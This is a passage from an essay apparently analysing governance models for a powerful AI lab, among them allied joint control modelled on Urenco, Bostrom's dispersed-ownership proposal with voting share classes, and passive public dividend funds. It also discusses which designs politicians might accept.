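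Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, has lasted much longer. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop the technology together, and a committee of the three governments must still approve important decisions unanimously. Each country had its own technology and plants, so none could simply take over the project. Sharing the technology also carried a danger. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where they helped the government build a nuclear weapon.

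Joint control of an AI lab would be more like Urenco if the partners kept something the United States needed, such as chipmaking machines or some of the data centres. The United States might accept that in return for money and a secure supply of chips. But Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build, which is a long time in AI.

### Dispersed and passive ownership

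*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies rather than putting it under government control. People and governments worldwide would be encouraged to buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to this.

Officials would lose their direct say over training, so political goods would count for less in the lab's decisions and profit for more. Safety would still depend on law, the company's charter and what its shareholders cared about. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than dividends, because a dangerous model could hurt them too.

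He would separate control rights from cash-flow rights by selling different kinds of shares. In his illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. If Class A made up 90 percent of the shares, Class B 9.9 percent and Class C 0.1 percent, the Class C holders would get a thousandth of the profits and about 35 percent of the votes. A government that acquired those shares and enough other votes could run the lab. Who gets the Class C shares therefore matters more than how many people around the world own Class A.

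Bostrom suggests protecting the company from seizure by its host government with pledges written into laws and treaties, and with data centres in several countries. If the United States broke its word, other governments could seize the facilities on their soil. Foreign states could also own shares, perhaps up to 20 percent each, and powerful Americans who held shares would lose money in a takeover. This is his answer to why anyone in power would accept the plan. Bostrom also argues that the plan would be fairer than an American state lab, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership.

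The United States would keep the power to block a product or stop development until a company met safety standards, but officials could also use that power to press for other things. Shleifer (1995) noticed this problem in Eastern Europe, where politicians and bureaucrats had too much control even over private business. Bostrom's single-company version might make it worse, because it allows the government to subsidise the company and hold back its competitors. A company that depends on such favours can't easily refuse officials' requests. Data centres in many countries would also give thieves more places to steal the model.

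A public fund that owned non-voting shares would be much easier to adopt, because politicians could pay voters a dividend and the company would keep its managers. But like the proposed stake in OpenAI, it would give the government a reason to dislike delays.

A broader fund would weaken that motive. If a fund owned 1 percent of every large company, a safety delay that wiped $100 billion off one lab's value would cost the fund $1 billion, but an accident that wiped $2 trillion off the rest of the market would cost it $20 billion. The fund would bear much more of the harm than the lab's own shareholders would. But it would have no votes, so it couldn't make the lab more careful.

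A later government could give itself voting rights by passing a law or exchanging its shares for voting shares. It probably wouldn't cut the dividend. When Governor Bill Walker cut Alaska's oil dividend by about half in 2016, the cut became one of the state's biggest political issues. Recipients of an AI dividend would defend their payment just as hard, and they might not object if the lab took more risks to increase it.

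### Who would agree to be restrained?

Politicians sometimes restrain themselves, usually because they get something for it. Britain's Labour government got cheaper borrowing, and the presidents who split the Atomic Energy Commission got an energy agency. Politicians may also want to bind their successors. A party that expects to lose the next election has good reason to keep its opponents from controlling a powerful AI lab, even if it would have liked to use the lab itself. President Reagan's 1982 order giving the head of the naval reactor programme an eight-year term limited later presidents more than it limited Reagan.

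An arm's-length board alone is the weakest answer to the objection. The government that creates it gives up little, because it still chooses the members and sets the budget. If a later government took back control, few people outside the lab would notice a loss. The seven safety features have much the same weakness. A government would probably adopt the reports and audits, and might adopt a board that only gives advice. The binding powers would need a law, and Congress would have the best chance of passing one before the lab existed, when no president was yet relying on it.

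A separate regulator has a better chance of putting safety first, because having one helps a government that wants people to accept a lab near their homes or trust its models. Once the regulator exists, courts can enforce its rules and legislators can defend it. But the history of the weapons plants suggests that politicians would exempt the government's own lab or give the regulator only the power to advise. The regulator would work only if it could stop a training run and didn't depend entirely on the president who wanted the run to go ahead.

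Dispersed ownership survives because it requires politicians to give up very little that they have now, and because shareholders would fight a takeover. It protects a company from the state, but it doesn't make the company put safety first. A non-voting fund is even easier to adopt, but it does even less for safety.

Joint control with allies offers the strongest protection against a government changing its mind, provided the allies hold something the lab can't do without. A hostile president could not then ignore their vetoes without losing chips or data centres. It is also the hardest design to start, since the leading country has the most to give up, and the United States may not need its partners' money. Its best chance would probably come from a chip shortage or a frightening accident that made Washington value allied help more than sole control.
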